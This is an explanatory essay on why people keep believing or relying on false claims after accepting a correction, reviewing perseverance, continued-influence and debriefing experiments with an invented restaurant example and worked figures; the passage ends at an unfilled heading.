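# Do people keep the corrections they accept? Belief persistence after retraction

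## What it means to accept a correction and then lose it

Belief persistence after correction is the tendency to keep believing a false claim, or to keep reasoning and feeling as though it were true, after learning that it is false. Psychologists have studied it in experiments since the 1970s, first with fake test results and case histories, then with invented news reports, and more recently with myths and false headlines already in circulation. In many of these experiments, participants have no stake in the claim, so stubbornness and wounded pride are poor explanations for the effect.

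Suppose Ruth tells her friend Colin that health inspectors shut the restaurant on their corner last spring. Colin, who knows the owner, tells Ruth that a pipe burst in the kitchen and the restaurant closed for two weeks for repairs, with no inspectors involved. Ruth says she must have got it wrong. A month later, when someone else suggests eating there, she asks if that's the place the inspectors closed.

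She may never have believed Colin. Conceding a point is an easy way to end a conversation, and he is a friend of the owner. Zhou and Shen (2025) point out in *Persistence of Misinformation* that people often pay little attention to corrections, argue against them or criticize their source. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) call people "dissenting" if they accurately remember that a claim was presented as false but believe it anyway.

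Or she believed him and forgot. The inspectors stayed in her memory and the burst pipe did not.

She may instead have remembered the correction but not used it. If someone had asked her directly whether inspectors closed the restaurant, she would have said no. But the question was where to eat, and the old claim came to mind first. According to Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*, a false claim stays in memory alongside its correction and competes with it. The claim can therefore still influence the thinking of people who accept the correction and can recall it when asked.

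Finally, Ruth may have kept an attitude that the claim created. She had thought of the restaurant as dirty for months before Colin spoke. She can accept everything he said about the pipe and still not fancy the food, and then repeat the old story without thinking to explain a distaste that the story caused. Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, named this a belief echo, an attitude that stays changed after a correction has removed the false belief behind it. Thorson found belief echoes in three experiments with negative political information, even when the correction came immediately, and Thorson's 2013 dissertation reports that a correction does not undo the damage even when people fully believe it. This is possibly because people draw further conclusions from a claim as they take it in. van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, propose that someone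 who reads about a fraud also infers something about the accused person's character. A correction that withdraws the fraud claim may leave that inference in place.

Ruth's remark is the same in all four cases. It takes further questions to tell them apart.

| What happened to the correction | "Did anyone tell you that story was false?" | "Did inspectors close it?" | "Why is it half empty on Fridays?" | "Would you like to eat there?" |
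|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth never believed it | Yes | Yes | "The hygiene trouble" | No |
| Ruth forgot it | No | Yes | "The hygiene trouble" | No |
| Ruth remembered it but did not use it | Yes | No | "The hygiene trouble" | Perhaps |
| Ruth kept the attitude | Yes | No | "No idea" | No |

People don't always fit a single row of the table, since someone can half doubt a correction and then half forget it. Still, an experimenter who asks only the second question will miss the last two failures, and one who asks only the fourth can't tell which failure occurred.

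### What the main terms measure

A correction is any message that an earlier claim is false, with or without reasons. A retraction is a correction that withdraws the claim and puts nothing in its place, as in "Inspectors never closed it." A refutation also explains why the claim is false, as Colin did with his burst pipe. Ecker and colleagues make the same distinction, but usage varies. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) uses "correction" to mean refutation and describes a refutation as supplying an alternative explanation. The difference matters in practice because, after a bare retraction, Ruth would still not know why the restaurant was dark for two weeks, and the inspectors would remain the only explanation she had heard.

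Three terms describe ways a claim can persist after it has been corrected. Writers outside the field often use them interchangeably, but each is based on a different measurement.

Belief perseverance means keeping a belief after the evidence that produced it has turned out to be worthless. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, note that when a friend won't change their mind about capital punishment or IQ tests, nobody can say how far the friend ought to move, only that a good objection calls for some movement. They argue that the standard is much firmer when all the evidence behind a belief is fictitious, because the belief should then return to where it was before. Experimenters can create this situation by inventing evidence and later telling participants that it was invented (debriefing). Any remaining difference between the belief and its starting point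 is perseverance. Debriefing removes the evidence but doesn't show that the conclusion is false, so participants can still think of other reasons it might be true.

In research on the continued influence effect, the correction withdraws the claim itself. People show the effect when, after the correction, they still rely on the claim in their reasoning more than people who never encountered it. Siebert and Siebert describe the traditional procedure, in which participants read a series of short items about an unfolding event (a warehouse fire, in the best-known version). A later item retracts an earlier one, and participants then answer open questions that the retracted item would readily answer. *The continued influence effect and situation models* gives another example, in which a waterworks shuts down because of dead fish and a news report blames a company for dumping chemicals. The report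 then clears the company, but readers still agree that it should take responsibility. Such questions can detect reliance on the claim in people who would answer a direct question correctly. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, the effect occurs even in people who demonstrably remember the correction.

These two lines of research have become less distinct. Siebert and Siebert note that newer studies of continued influence do not always use an unfolding event or open questions, which makes some of them similar to perseverance experiments.

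Belief regression is the return of belief towards its earlier level in the weeks after a correction first lowered it. Swire-Thompson and colleagues distinguish it from the continued influence effect, which is the use of a corrected claim in general, whereas regression concerns how long the correction's effect lasts. A researcher can observe perseverance or continued influence in a single session, but detecting regression takes at least two measurements after the correction, some time apart. Continued influence can occur without regression if a person's belief falls only halfway and then stays there for a year. Belief may also fall all the way and then climb back by the following month.

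### Three groups, two comparisons

Suppose Ruth, just after her talk with Colin, rates the statement "Inspectors closed the restaurant" at 4 on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). We can learn very little from this rating alone, because she might have been at 9 before he spoke, or already at 4. Even someone who had never heard anything about the restaurant might answer above 0, since inspectors do close restaurants.

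To interpret a 4, a researcher needs to assign people at random to three groups. One group never sees the claim, another sees the claim without a correction, and the third sees the claim and then its correction. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, describe these as the standard conditions for research on continued influence. The experiments in *Did he or didn't he?* used these conditions. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them dull. For two of the groups, one statement reported something discreditable, such as an affair with his best friend's wife, and only one of those groups later read a retraction. The remaining group read a neutral statement instead of the discreditable one.

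Now some invented results for the restaurant. The people who never met the claim give it an average of 2. Those who met it uncorrected give it 7, and those who met it with a correction give it 4. Two subtractions follow:

- Correction effect = uncorrected − corrected = 7 − 4 = 3
- Persistence effect = corrected − never met = 4 − 2 = 2

The correction effect is how much lower belief is among people who saw a false claim with a correction than among people who saw it without one. The persistence effect is how much higher belief is among people who saw the claim and its correction than among people who never saw the claim. The two effects add up to the effect of the uncorrected claim, which here is 5 points (7 for the uncorrected group minus 2 for the group that never saw the claim). If the corrected group scored higher than the uncorrected group, at 8 for instance, the correction effect would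 be negative. This is called a backfire effect.

Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, define the two measures in the same way for separate groups and add a version for experiments that follow the same people. In that version, the correction effect is the change in rating from after the claim to after the correction, and the persistence effect is the change from before the claim to after the correction.

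Many experiments allow only one of the comparisons. Among the experiments on science-related claims that Chan and Albarracin reviewed, 28% gave both effects, 45% gave only the correction effect and 27% only the persistence effect. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* presents a two-group design as the standard one, comparing people who were corrected with people who never saw the claim. In the restaurant example, the 4 and the 2 alone can't show whether the correction lowered belief from 7 or had no effect on a belief that the claim had only raised to 4. If the experiment had produced only the 7 and the 4, the 4 might simply be what people think of a restaurant they know nothing about, which would mean the correction had worked completely.

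Even the full set of numbers can be used to argue either that corrections work or that they fail. This correction removed three of the five points that the claim had added, but people who heard both the claim and the correction still rate the claim twice as high as people who heard neither. Real data show the same pattern. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments), found large correction effects and large persistence effects in the same body of research. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, concludes that debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them.

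Merging the two effects into a single score can mislead. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, criticises a meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin that counted correction effects as positive and persistence effects as negative, then pooled them. He imagines a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five. One could record five pounds lost or five pounds not lost, but nobody would average +5 and −5 and conclude that the diet had no effect. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. In the restaurant example, the pooled score would be (3 − 2) / 2, or half a point, and a correction that removed exactly half of the added belief would score zero. Chan and Albarracin reply that they never suggested corrections had no effect, and that a zero on their measure means as much correction as persistence. That measure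 is coherent, but it does not show whether correcting people does any good, which is what most readers want to know.

The better comparison depends on the decision. Ruth has already heard the story, and Colin can only choose whether to speak or keep quiet, so he needs to know the correction effect. An editor who is thinking of printing an unchecked story now and correcting it later should look at the persistence effect, because it measures how much of the story's influence remains after the correction.

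### Why the test has to wait

The retention interval is the time between a correction and the test of its effect. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that the vast majority of studies measure belief immediately after the correction, although what people believe later matters more outside the laboratory.

An immediate test can detect disbelief in the correction, failure to use it and a lingering attitude. But it detects almost no forgetting, because a participant who read the correction four minutes ago has had no time to forget it. Suppose two corrections of the restaurant story both lower belief from 7 to 4. A month later, people who read the first correction are still at 4, but those who read the second are back at 6, so two thirds of the original drop has gone. The immediate ratings could not have revealed this difference.

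Delayed tests are harder to interpret because people forget claims as well as corrections. Suppose the uncorrected group falls from 7 to 5 over the month because people forget the story, while the corrected group stays at 4. The correction effect has shrunk from 3 points to 1, even though nobody has gone back to the false belief. A delayed test therefore has to include the uncorrected group again, and preferably the group that never encountered the claim.

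A study also has to measure whether people remember the correction. A rise in belief after a month could come from people who have forgotten the correction, or from people who remember it but no longer find it convincing. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) had participants rate how true a headline was and whether they remembered a correction on the topic, both immediately and after a week or a month. In the one-month study by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, forgetting increased over time, while dissent from remembered corrections stayed about level. A reminder might be all Ruth needs if she has forgotten the correction, but it would do little if she suspected from the start that Colin was covering for his friend.

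## Beliefs that survive when all their evidence is discredited

Psychologists who deceive people in an experiment usually tell them the truth before they go home, assuming that this undoes the deception. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) tested that assumption in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*. Their participants read suicide notes and tried to tell the real ones from the fakes, which the experimenters described as a measure of social sensitivity and empathy. The experimenters then told each participant that she had done well or badly, a result they had picked at random beforehand.

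After the 1975 experiments, the researchers told participants that the results they had received were false. According to Anderson and colleagues, two of whom had also run those experiments, participants understood and accepted this debriefing. Even so, the results strongly influenced how participants rated their own ability and how well they expected to do in future.

Ross and colleagues ran two experiments, one with 60 high school students and one with 144 undergraduates, all of them female. In the second, other participants watched the session and overheard the debriefing, and they too kept their first impression of the person they had watched. Protecting one's pride doesn't explain why observers would do this, or why someone would keep believing that she herself had failed.

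Some participants received a longer "process" debriefing, in which the experimenters also discussed perseverance and its causes. This generally removed the false self-ratings. Participants may have recognised what they were doing and adjusted for it. But they had also just heard that people cling to discredited results, so they may simply have given the answer they thought the experimenter would find sensible.

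After the ordinary debriefing, a participant knows that her score was random but still doesn't know what her real score would have been. Suppose that on hearing she had done well, she remembered once helping a depressed friend. She really did help the friend, and that still seems like a reason to think she would be good at the task.

### Two firefighters

Anderson and colleagues tested whether people also persevere in theories about the world, even when the evidence was thin to begin with. They gave Stanford undergraduates a booklet about two firefighters, one successful and one not, with each man's answers to five dilemmas that offered a risky and a cautious option. The successful man was the risk-taker in half the booklets and the cautious one in the other half. The students looked for the relationship between risk-taking and success, then wrote a page explaining it.

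Two thirds of them then read in a debriefing that the experimenters had made up the crucial information, had given other students the opposite pattern, and did not know the true relationship. Finally, all the students anonymously estimated what percentage of successful firefighters' choices would be risky, and did the same for unsuccessful firefighters. Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives a score between −100 and 100, where a positive score indicates a belief that risk-takers make better firefighters.

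| | Booklet favoured risk | Booklet favoured caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not debriefed | 51.8 | −14.2 | 66.0 |
| Debriefed | 36.0 | −1.3 | 37.3 |

The gap in the bottom row is 37.3 points, so 57% of the 66-point gap survived debriefing. If debriefing had worked fully, the gap would be about zero, because students got their booklets at random. On each of two further measures, which asked about new dilemmas and new trainees, 71% of the gap survived.

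Anderson and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the students' theories as surviving "virtually intact". They say this because the drop after debriefing was not statistically significant, but each undebriefed group had only ten students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop. In their next experiment, debriefing did weaken beliefs significantly.

Ten more students, who got no information about how successful either firefighter had been, gave an average score of 25.5, so people seem to assume that risk-takers do somewhat better. Compared with that baseline, the booklet that favoured risk had raised the score by 26.3 points, of which 10.5 (40%) remained after debriefing. The booklet that favoured caution had lowered it by 39.7 points, of which 26.8 (68%) remained. These figures are rougher than the gap between the two debriefed groups, because the ten students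 attended separate sessions and the experimenters did not assign them at random. The gap is informative without a baseline, and whether or not risk-takers really do better, because the two groups still disagreed when neither had any evidence left.

### Why a conclusion can outlive its data

Anderson and colleagues think the belief survives because students come up with an explanation for it. A student who sees that the successful man took risks looks for a reason and easily finds one: fires are dangerous, and a firefighter who hangs back can't put them out. A student who sees the opposite pattern reasons that rash firefighters get people killed. Neither reason depends on the two men in the booklet, so after the debriefing the student still has it, and it still makes the relationship seem likely. Anderson and colleagues compare this to a scientist who has worked out why early humans would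 have settled in a region, and who still thinks they did after the fossils turn out to be worthless as evidence.

Ruth would be in the same position if, when she first heard about the inspectors, she had thought to herself that the restaurant was cheap and had a tiny kitchen. Learning about Colin's burst pipe would not change either fact.

The written explanations gave some support to this idea. Some students misunderstood the task and only restated that the better firefighter in the booklet took more risks, or fewer. Others gave a general principle, and they kept more of their belief after debriefing than those students did. But they may have been more convinced from the start, and in the next experiment the same difference was weak and not significant.

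To test the idea directly, the experimenters next gave sixty students the same booklets, but this time asked only some of them to write an explanation before the debriefing. The table shows the gap between students whose booklets favoured risk and those whose booklets favoured caution. It also shows the gap that remained after debriefing as a percentage of the gap among students who were not debriefed.

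| Measure | Not debriefed, no explanation | Debriefed after explaining | Debriefed, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risky choices | 111.4 | 74.3 (67%) | 53.5 (48%) |
| Choices on new dilemmas | 80.6 | 67.6 (84%) | 36.0 (45%) |
| Success of new trainees | 5.2 | 3.8 (73%) | 0.8 (15%) |

Explaining made the belief harder to remove. The effect was significant when Anderson and colleagues combined the three measures, but not for predicted risky choices alone. On that measure, students whose booklets favoured risk scored about the same with or without an explanation (39.0 and 39.5). The difference came from students whose booklets favoured caution, who scored −35.3 with an explanation and −14.0 without one. People may need an explanation more when a pattern contradicts what they already assume. With ten students in a group, the contrast between the two booklets could also be due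 to chance.

People did not have to write an explanation for the belief to persist, since much of the gap remained without one on two of the three measures. This fits the theory if people explain things to themselves unprompted, but it also means the experiment can't show that explanation is the whole cause. The experiment also had no undebriefed group that wrote explanations, so explaining may have strengthened the belief before the debriefing rather than protected it afterwards.

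The students seem to have kept their beliefs even though they accepted the debriefing. In interviews afterwards, all of them could describe it accurately and none voiced suspicion. They just thought that the relationship they had studied happened to be the true one. Several were worried for the experimenters, because they thought nobody given the opposite booklets could find that pattern plausible.

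### When people know in advance that it is false

A 1985 result is a problem for this account. In *The Transparency of Denial*, Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff told people that the feedback they were about to receive would be false, and it affected them anyway. These people never had a reason to form the belief, so it is odd to say that it persevered. On the rival account, merely taking in a statement gives it some influence on later judgements, and a denial does not cancel that influence, whether it comes before or after the statement.

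The two accounts are compatible up to a point, because people can think of reasons for something they don't believe. Anderson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explaining a possible event in someone's life made it seem more likely. A warning in advance may not prevent this effect. But the 1985 result counts against the idea that people have to be deceived first, and it suggests that a firmer or earlier denial won't solve the problem. If explanations sustain the belief, an explanation of the opposite should work better than a denial.

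Siebert and Siebert used the firefighter example again in a 2023 test. Their 366 participants, most of them in the UK, read an invented summary of a study, with two invented cases, in which risk-takers made better firefighters. Average opinion rose from 4.26 to 5.55 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means no relationship. The experimenters then revealed that the study had never taken place, and opinion fell to 5.10. About 65% of the shift therefore remained, although nobody had asked these participants to write an explanation.

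Of the 366 participants, 251 were still noticeably above their own starting point, and Siebert and Siebert divided them into four groups. The group that did an unrelated task stayed 1.19 points above its starting point. The group that read about belief perseverance, with an example and a warning, ended 0.76 above, and the group that wrote three arguments for the opposite view ended 0.78 above. The group that read three ready-made arguments for the opposite view and then thought about them ended 0.12 below, which is not statistically different from its starting point.

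The group that read about perseverance received something close to the 1975 process debriefing, but the reading removed only about a third of the remaining effect. Ross and colleagues' participants heard their debriefing from an experimenter, and a conversation may be harder to skim than a page of text. The explanation theory predicts the success of the ready-made arguments, but that success is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Three arguments that caution makes better firefighters would presumably lower anyone's score, even that of someone who had never seen the fake study. The participants may have returned to their starting point because two opposite influences happened to be about equal.

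Neither the 1975 nor the 1980 experiment appears to have been directly replicated in a preregistered study, one whose method and analysis were committed to in advance. Siebert and Siebert's experiment reproduced the general effect with a much larger sample, but it used different materials and did not compare two groups who had read opposite cases.

### What participants need to hear

Most recent work on debriefing has the practical aim of making sure that participants don't leave an experiment with false beliefs. McFarland and colleagues (2007) tried explaining to participants how the false feedback worked. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, report that revised debriefings like this tend to work better than standard ones, though few researchers use them.

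Greenspan and Loftus then compared different kinds of debriefing. Students watched a video of a theft and answered questions about it. For some students, two of the questions each contained a false detail, changing a woman's gray jacket to red and the stolen wallet to a camera. In one experiment with 439 students, some received no debriefing and others received a typical one, which mentioned that there had been misinformation. A third group received an enhanced debriefing that also explained how memory errors arise and identified one of the two false details, the stolen item. About a week later, the students answered the questions again.

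Among students who had accepted the false stolen item, 76% still reported it with no debriefing, 65% after the typical debriefing and 18% after the enhanced one. For the jacket, which no debriefing mentioned, the figures were 77%, 78% and 74%. The enhanced debriefing's lesson about memory alone did almost nothing, since the same students had read it and still reported the jacket. The large drop for the stolen item required a statement about that specific detail.

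This is a milder failure than the one in the firefighter experiments, because nobody had told the students that the jacket wasn't red. They knew only that something they had read was false, and they had no way to tell what.

When experimenters do name the falsehood, debriefing can work very well. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, followed up 1,547 people a week after showing them invented news stories about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. False memories and beliefs about the stories had declined, and the stories' small effects on people's health plans had disappeared. For ethical reasons, the study had no undebriefed group, so some of the decline could have happened anyway. Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020), in *Fool Me Twice*, had a better comparison group, made up of new recruits who had seen neither the invented story nor a debriefing. Six months after an experiment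 with made-up stories about the Irish abortion referendum, 14% of the original participants reported remembering an invented scandal about campaign posters, down from 24% during the experiment and compared with 21% of the new recruits.

A false memory from one's own childhood is a harder test. In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) told 123 people that they had got lost in a shopping centre at the age of five. The story included real details from a relative, usually their mother. After two interviews, 17 participants said they remembered the event and another 64 believed it had happened. The interviewer then told participants that the researchers had made the story up, explained why, and discussed how memory can go wrong.

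The number of people who remembered or believed the story fell from 81 of 123 to 17 of the 118 who answered after the debriefing, and to 12 of 101 three days later. Belief faded faster than memory. Of the 13 people who still reported a memory right after the debriefing, nine no longer believed it. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* describes a similar result from a small experiment with doctored videos, where debriefing undid people's belief that they had performed certain actions but was less clearly successful at undoing their memories of those actions.

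One participant who still believed the shopping-centre story explained that "it's the type of thing that would have happened". Much the same reasoning sustained the firefighter theories, and here it isn't unreasonable, because small children do get lost in shops. Two participants who both remembered and believed the event three days later seemed to be thinking of a different occasion. Greene and colleagues had no group that never heard the story, so we can't know how many people would have said yes without hearing it.

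This result differs greatly from the 1980 one, most likely because the experimenters withdrew different things. Greene and colleagues told participants that a particular event had not happened. Anderson and colleagues told students that two case histories were invented, but it could still be true that risk-takers make better firefighters.

Some effects of deception may not depend on a false belief. In *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (2018), Miketta gave people false negative feedback about themselves and found that debriefing did not restore their well-being. The effects lasted a day or longer. Miketta and Friese later published this work in *Debriefed but still troubled?* (2019). In other experiments, participants played a virtual ball game in which the other players left them out. A revised debriefing, supposedly the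 most effective kind, did not repair their mood, and the after-effects lasted for several hours.

This is not clear evidence of perseverance, because Miketta also showed people distressing film clips, with no deception involved, and some after-effects lasted three weeks. An unpleasant experience can leave people feeling worse without giving them a mistaken belief, and explaining the experiment does not make the experience any less unpleasant.

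### Withdrawn and unreplicated research

Outside the laboratory, the closest equivalent to a debriefing is the retraction of a scientific paper for fabricated data. Readers learn that the evidence never existed, but usually not whether the conclusion is true. Participants in Siebert and Siebert (2023) were in almost exactly this position, because they read a summary of a study and later learned that it had never taken place.

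Siebert and Siebert (2024), in *Enhancing misinformation correction*, repeated the procedure on a subject that people already had views about. The 876 participants read a fabricated blog article, which said an international study had found that companies are more productive when their employees work remotely. Average opinion rose from 4.08 to 4.82 on the seven-point scale, and fell only to 4.62 after the experimenters revealed that the article was invented. So 73% of the shift remained. This is a larger share than in the firefighter experiment, but the initial shift was smaller (0.74 points against 1.29).

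Fewer participants showed perseverance this time, 42% compared with 68.5% in 2023. Siebert and Siebert suggest that people with existing opinions are harder to move in the first place. That is plausible, but they had also changed the criterion: to count, a participant had to end up at least 0.2 points above their starting opinion in 2023 and at least 0.5 in 2024. The percentage would probably have fallen even if people had behaved the same way. Both experiments tested opinion within minutes, so they can't show what readers of a withdrawn paper believe a year later.

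More often, a finding loses its support because other researchers repeat the study and get a different result. A failed replication is less decisive than a debriefing, because the second study may be the one that went wrong, and most readers have to judge by indirect signs. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) examined two of these signs: where the contradictory report appears and how the original authors react.

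In one experiment, 96 Americans imagined reading a striking finding in a prestigious journal that seemed true to them, and then a report that it did not hold. When the report appeared in a low-ranked online journal and the original researchers made no comment, participants put the chance that the finding was correct at 79%. That fell to 50% if the report appeared in the same prestigious journal instead, to 42% if the original researchers conceded, and to 16% if both happened. A second experiment, which did not mention the journals' prestige, produced lower figures in the same order, from 59% down to 14%.

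A concession by the original authors comes closest to a debriefing, because the people who supplied the evidence take it back. Its large effect is encouraging, but the cases were imaginary, and because each participant rated all four versions, it was fairly obvious what was supposed to matter.

Eriksson and Simpson therefore ran another experiment with a real finding, that Americans greatly underestimate how unequally wealth is distributed in their country. The 73 participants all had at least a master's degree in a social science. At first they gave the finding a 74% chance of being valid. News of a failed replication lowered this by 21 points if it had appeared in the same journal and by 9 points if it had appeared in a lesser one. Participants then read a detailed account of both studies' methods and results, and their estimates fell by a further 11 and 14 points respectively, which was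 not a significant difference. Even after everyone had read the same description of the research, estimates had fallen by 23 points in total among participants who believed the replication came from the lesser journal, compared with 32 in the other group.

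## Using a retracted claim while remembering the retraction

The students who read about the two firefighters could accept the debriefing and keep their theory without contradicting themselves. Participants in research on continued influence can't do that, yet many who can repeat the correction still use the claim. Much of the evidence comes from a single story about a fire in a stationery warehouse.

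### Paint and gas in an empty closet

Johnson and Seifert took the story from a 1988 experiment by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. Many later researchers have adapted the version Johnson and Seifert published in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Their earlier paper, *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), describes one of their experiments step by step.

Sixty-four University of Michigan undergraduates each read a booklet of 13 messages about the fire, one to a page, without turning back. In Message 5, they read that a closet in the warehouse held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. The paint and gas would explain much of the fire's behaviour described in later messages, including the explosions and toxic fumes. In Message 12, a police investigator called Lucas reported that the closet had been empty before the fire. This bare retraction gave no alternative explanation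 for the explosions and fumes.

After reading, the students summarized the reports, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions were about facts in the messages. Ten more required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions, why the fire was so intense and why an insurer might refuse to pay. Two questions at the very end asked whether the student had noticed a correction, so they could not remind anyone of the retraction while they were explaining the fire.

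Students in a control group read that the closet was empty and never heard about paint. On average, they gave 1.3 answers that fitted a story of carelessly stored paint and gas, compared with 3.5 from students who had read the claim and then the retraction. The retraction group also mentioned the paint or gas directly, without contradicting it, 2.7 times, compared with 1.0 in the control group. Yet everyone in the retraction group had reported the correction somewhere in their answers, and they remembered the rest of the story as well as the control group did.

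Another group read the retraction in Message 6, directly after the claim. Johnson and Seifert wanted to test an idea from the perseverance research, that people build explanations on a claim before the correction arrives and then can't find them all afterwards. If that were the whole problem, the claim should have had almost no effect on these students, because they learned that the closet was empty before they read about the explosions and fumes. But they gave an average of 4.0 answers that fitted the paint and gas, slightly more than students who had read six more messages before the retraction, and 90.9% of them recalled the correction.

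So students seem to have brought the paint back into the story after learning that it wasn't there. The experiment doesn't completely rule out inferences left over from before the correction, because a reader can think "flammable" in the time it takes to turn a page. Still, it is hard to see why inferences made in a few seconds would have as much effect as those made over several pages.

This experiment had no group that read the claim without a correction, so it can't show whether the retraction helped. In *The Implications of Corrections*, Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994) tested 116 students, using both comparison groups and four different corrections. The table shows the average number of answers, out of nine inference questions, that fitted the paint and gas. Hedged answers include phrases such as "if there was paint".

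| What students read about the closet | All answers | Stated outright | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was empty (no claim) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Paint and gas, never corrected | 4.05 | 3.95 | 0.11 |
| Paint and gas, then empty | 2.16 | 1.79 | 0.37 |
| Paint and gas, then empty, and none ever on the premises | 3.16 | 2.42 | 0.74 |
| Paint and gas, then cans of coffee and soda instead | 1.85 | 1.40 | 0.45 |
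| Paint and gas, then a delivery that never arrived | 1.74 | 1.21 | 0.53 |

For the plain retraction, the correction effect is 1.89 answers (4.05 minus 2.16) and the persistence effect is 1.46 (2.16 minus 0.70). The retraction removed a little more than half of what the claim had added. Across the four corrected groups, 96% of students recalled the correction.

The inference questions measure how readily people mention the paint, which is not quite the same as how many believe the claim. The scorer's examples of answers that relied on the claim include "They thought oil and paint cans", which could be an accurate report of what the police once believed. And a question about what *could* have caused the fumes invites people to list possibilities. In another warehouse experiment, reported in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993), 64.5% of all participants, including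 students who had never read a retraction, mentioned the paint or gas at least once without contradicting it, but only 13.1% named it when asked directly what was responsible for the fire.

### What the comparison group should have heard

Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, looked for a successful direct replication of the 1994 experiment and found none. They translated the story into French and ran the experiment online with 21 people who read the claim and its retraction and 23 who read only that the closet was empty. Participants divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions, instead of writing their own answers. One answer to each question fitted the retracted claim about paint and gas.

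Spreading the 60 points evenly would have put 15 on the paint answers. The control group, which had not read the claim, gave them 15.78, barely more than that. The group that had read the claim and its correction gave them 21.67, more than a third of the points, although the two groups remembered the story about equally well.

This effect is real but smaller than the original. Its size, measured as *d* (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores), was 0.69, compared with 1.52 in the 1994 experiment. The French figure is also very uncertain because the study had so few people, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.29. Laurent and colleagues had no uncorrected group, so they couldn't measure the correction effect.

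Connor Desai and Reimers had already used the story in four online experiments, reported in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (2019), and their results are more awkward. The last two experiments added an unusual comparison group, whose Message 6 only advised local residents to keep their doors and windows shut. This group first read about the paint later, in the retraction, which was reworded to make sense on its own: a closet reportedly containing oil paint and gas cylinders had actually been empty.

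People who had seen the retraction still used the claim about the paint. In the experiment where 166 people divided points among set answers, those who had seen only the retraction relied on the claim about as much as those who had seen the claim and then the retraction. Both groups relied on it significantly less than people who had read the claim uncorrected. In the other experiment, where 157 people wrote their own answers, the three groups did not differ significantly. That result is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the retraction had no effect or that the questions were too insensitive to detect one.

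Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that the paint was available in memory when people looked for a cause. Laurent and colleagues object that people might think of paint or gas unprompted, and that equal scores in the two groups could just as well mean that the retraction had worked completely. The objection is sound, because people in the Michigan control groups, who had read nothing about paint, still gave about one answer that fitted it. A score above zero is therefore not evidence of influence. The experiment needed a group that had never heard of the paint to show whether the two online groups were equally influenced or equally unaffected.

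The French experiment had such a group, which scored lower than the people who read the claim and its retraction. The two studies suggest that mentioning the paint inside a denial may be enough to make people use it. But the studies differed in language and procedure. For example, Connor Desai and Reimers kept each message on screen for at least ten seconds, while the French participants read at their own pace.

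The right baseline depends on what a researcher wants to know. Suppose Ruth had never heard the restaurant story, and Colin told her that inspectors had never closed the place, whatever people said. She would now associate the restaurant with inspectors, even though nobody had told her the story was true.

To measure the persistence effect, researchers compare people who heard the claim and the correction with people who heard neither. This comparison can't show how the effect arises, because the people who heard both were exposed to the claim twice, once as news and once in the denial. Comparing them with people who heard only the correction isolates the extra harm done by first believing the claim. In the online experiments, that harm was too small to detect. A third comparison, between people who heard only the correction and people who heard neither, matters to anyone considering denying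 a rumour their audience hasn't heard.

The online results also call for caution because only a little over half of participants reported the retraction when prompted, compared with over 90% in Michigan. Connor Desai and Reimers think that many of the rest remembered it but didn't realise they were being asked about it. That may be true of some, but in one of their earlier experiments, only 23% of people who had read the retraction correctly chose "empty" when asked what the closet had contained. Some of the online participants were probably relying on a claim they didn't know had been retracted.

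### Where the retraction gets lost

Suppose someone asks Ruth why the restaurant is half empty on Fridays, and she answers "the hygiene trouble", although she could repeat Colin's correction. Psychologists have proposed three points at which the correction could have failed to affect her answer.

The denial may never have become part of Ruth's understanding of what happened. On this account, people who follow a story build a mental model of how one event leads to another. Withdrawing a central cause leaves a gap in the model, and people may prefer a complete model that is wrong to a correct one with a gap. Ruth would then remember the denial as a separate fact without revising her model of the story. If this is right, a claim should persist most when it explains something, and a replacement cause should weaken it. A claim that people hear only as part of its denial should not influence them,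 because it was never part of their model.

Alternatively, the correction may be in memory but fail to come to mind. A question about empty tables is more likely to remind people of a hygiene scandal than of a chat with Colin. This account can also cover people who meet the claim only in a denial, since they too can recall the paint but not the "no". In one version, the claim comes to mind automatically because it is familiar, so repeating it should make the problem worse.

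Ruth might also remember the correction and still rely on the story. She might doubt Colin, which raises separate questions about when a correction deserves belief. But she might accept what he said and still feel that the story is relevant, or that it is the only answer she has. This account predicts that people will use a claim even while recognising that it is false or misleading.

### Testing the three accounts

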